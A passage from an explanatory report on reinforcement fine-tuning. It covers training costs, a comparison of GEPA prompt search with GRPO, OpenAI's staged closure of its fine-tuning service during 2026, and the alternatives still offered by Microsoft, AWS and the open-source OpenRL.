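The estimates for the complete training sets remained theoretical because OpenAI's content filters rejected those sets, although the same data caused no problems in SFT. The filters even flagged text like that found in major newspapers, and Jesson had to try several random subsets before one passed.

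According to Microsoft's documentation, its service automatically pauses a job when training and grading costs reach a total of $5,000. The customer can then deploy the latest checkpoint or resume the job, but a resumed job has no further spending limit. At OpenAI's prices, the full customer-service job would reach the $5,000 limit before it was half finished.

Small open models are far cheaper to train. Sagtani and Garg's whole study cost less than $9 in computing. Chaudhry's GRPO runs took about 15 to 25 GPU-hours each, which would cost $45 to $75 per run at an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour. These figures leave out the engineers' time. Building the infrastructure to train an agent can be a large project. Cognition gave every attempt its own virtual machine with a separate copy of the code, so that parallel attempts couldn't interfere with each other.

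### Searching for a better prompt instead

A developer with a grader can also use it to improve the prompt without changing the model's parameters. GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) runs the model on some tasks, then gives a language model the attempts, the scores and any written feedback. The language model identifies what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. GEPA keeps several of the resulting prompts, including ones that do best on only some of the examples, and revises them further.

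In the original tests on four tasks, GEPA beat GRPO by an average of 10% and by as much as 20%, while using up to 35 times fewer sampled answers. One likely reason is that written feedback carries more information than a score. An error message can show the language model which field is missing, whereas GRPO has to correct the same mistake by comparing many scores.

The result depends on the setting. GRPO had 24,000 sampled answers, far fewer than the million or more in some research runs, and further training might have narrowed the gap. Training can also make a model better at carrying out a skill that a prompt can only describe. Later work suggests that the two methods complement each other. In *Multi-module GRPO* (2025), Ziems, Soylu and colleagues combined prompt search with GRPO and got 5% higher accuracy on average than with prompt search alone.

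Microsoft (2026) advises customers to test different system prompts and get the best performance they can from prompting before they train a model, and Zi and Hang give similar advice. Few of the published customer results use a carefully optimized prompt as the baseline, so better prompts alone might have produced some of the reported gains.

### Availability in December 2026

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages, which OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets out:

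- On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting training jobs from organizations that had never used fine-tuning.
- On July 2, it stopped accepting them from organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.
- It scheduled the shutdown of o4-mini, including fine-tuned versions, for October 23.
- On January 6, 2027, the remaining customers will lose the ability to start new jobs.

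The October date matters most for RFT, because o4-mini is the only model that OpenAI's guide lists for it. Zi and Hang also mention GPT-5 as an option for agents, but OpenAI has scheduled the August 2025 version for shutdown on December 11. OpenAI therefore has few if any options left for RFT, even for customers who can still start jobs until January.

Fine-tuned models at OpenAI work only until the company retires their base model. Zi and Hang propose retraining a newer base model with the same grader, tools and data. This is possible only if the provider offers a newer model for training, and OpenAI no longer plans to offer one.

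Other providers still offer RFT. Microsoft's documentation lists o4-mini as generally available for RFT and GPT-5 as available by invitation. Amazon introduced RFT on its Bedrock service in December 2025 for its own Nova models. In February 2026 it added two models with downloadable weights, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B, according to AWS's *Reinforcement fine-tuning on Amazon Bedrock with OpenAI-Compatible APIs*. AWS says that another Amazon service, SageMaker AI, supports code graders and language-model judges.

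Developers can also run the whole process themselves. *Model fine-tuning on Kubernetes* (Anthony, 2026) describes OpenRL, which runs on a company's own cluster. Google released it as a research preview in June 2026 and has since donated it to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry body for open-source infrastructure. OpenRL separates the training method from the management of the machines, so researchers can change one without changing the other. A company that trains an open-weight model this way can keep the trained model for as long as it wants.

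### Why OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI told developers by email that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones, and that prompting is now cheaper and faster. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the company as seeing "fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". This explanation fits SFT better than RFT, because customers often used SFT to get a particular format or style, while the RFT customers wanted better judgement on hard cases. A newer general model may also beat a fine-tuned o3-mini at tax work or medical coding, but OpenAI has published no comparison.

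Rinat Abdullin, an AI consultant whom Sawers quotes, thinks that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, slow and risky compared with the alternatives, for both vendors and users. Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells monitoring tools for AI systems, thinks that a few companies with their own machine-learning teams, such as Cursor and Cognition, are doing more reinforcement learning than ever, while everyone else improves the prompts, tools and tests around a standard model. If so, a self-service fine-tuning product would suit neither group.

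Customers have suggested other reasons. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one developer points out that OpenAI offered only o4-mini for reinforcement learning and GPT-4.1 models for SFT, which limited what anyone could do with the service. Another suspects a shortage of processors. A user in a second thread, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, guesses that the company wants to save money. These explanations are guesses, but the first weakens the argument that demand fell, because low use of an outdated model is poor evidence that customers don't want to train a current one.

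An announcement from Microsoft provides some indirect evidence of demand. In February 2026, about ten weeks before OpenAI's announcement, Microsoft's *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (2026) said that existing customers could continue training these two older models, and that hundreds of customers had processed trillions of tokens with fine-tuned versions. That is substantial use by a small number of customers, but it doesn't concern RFT. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has published how many RFT jobs its customers ran.
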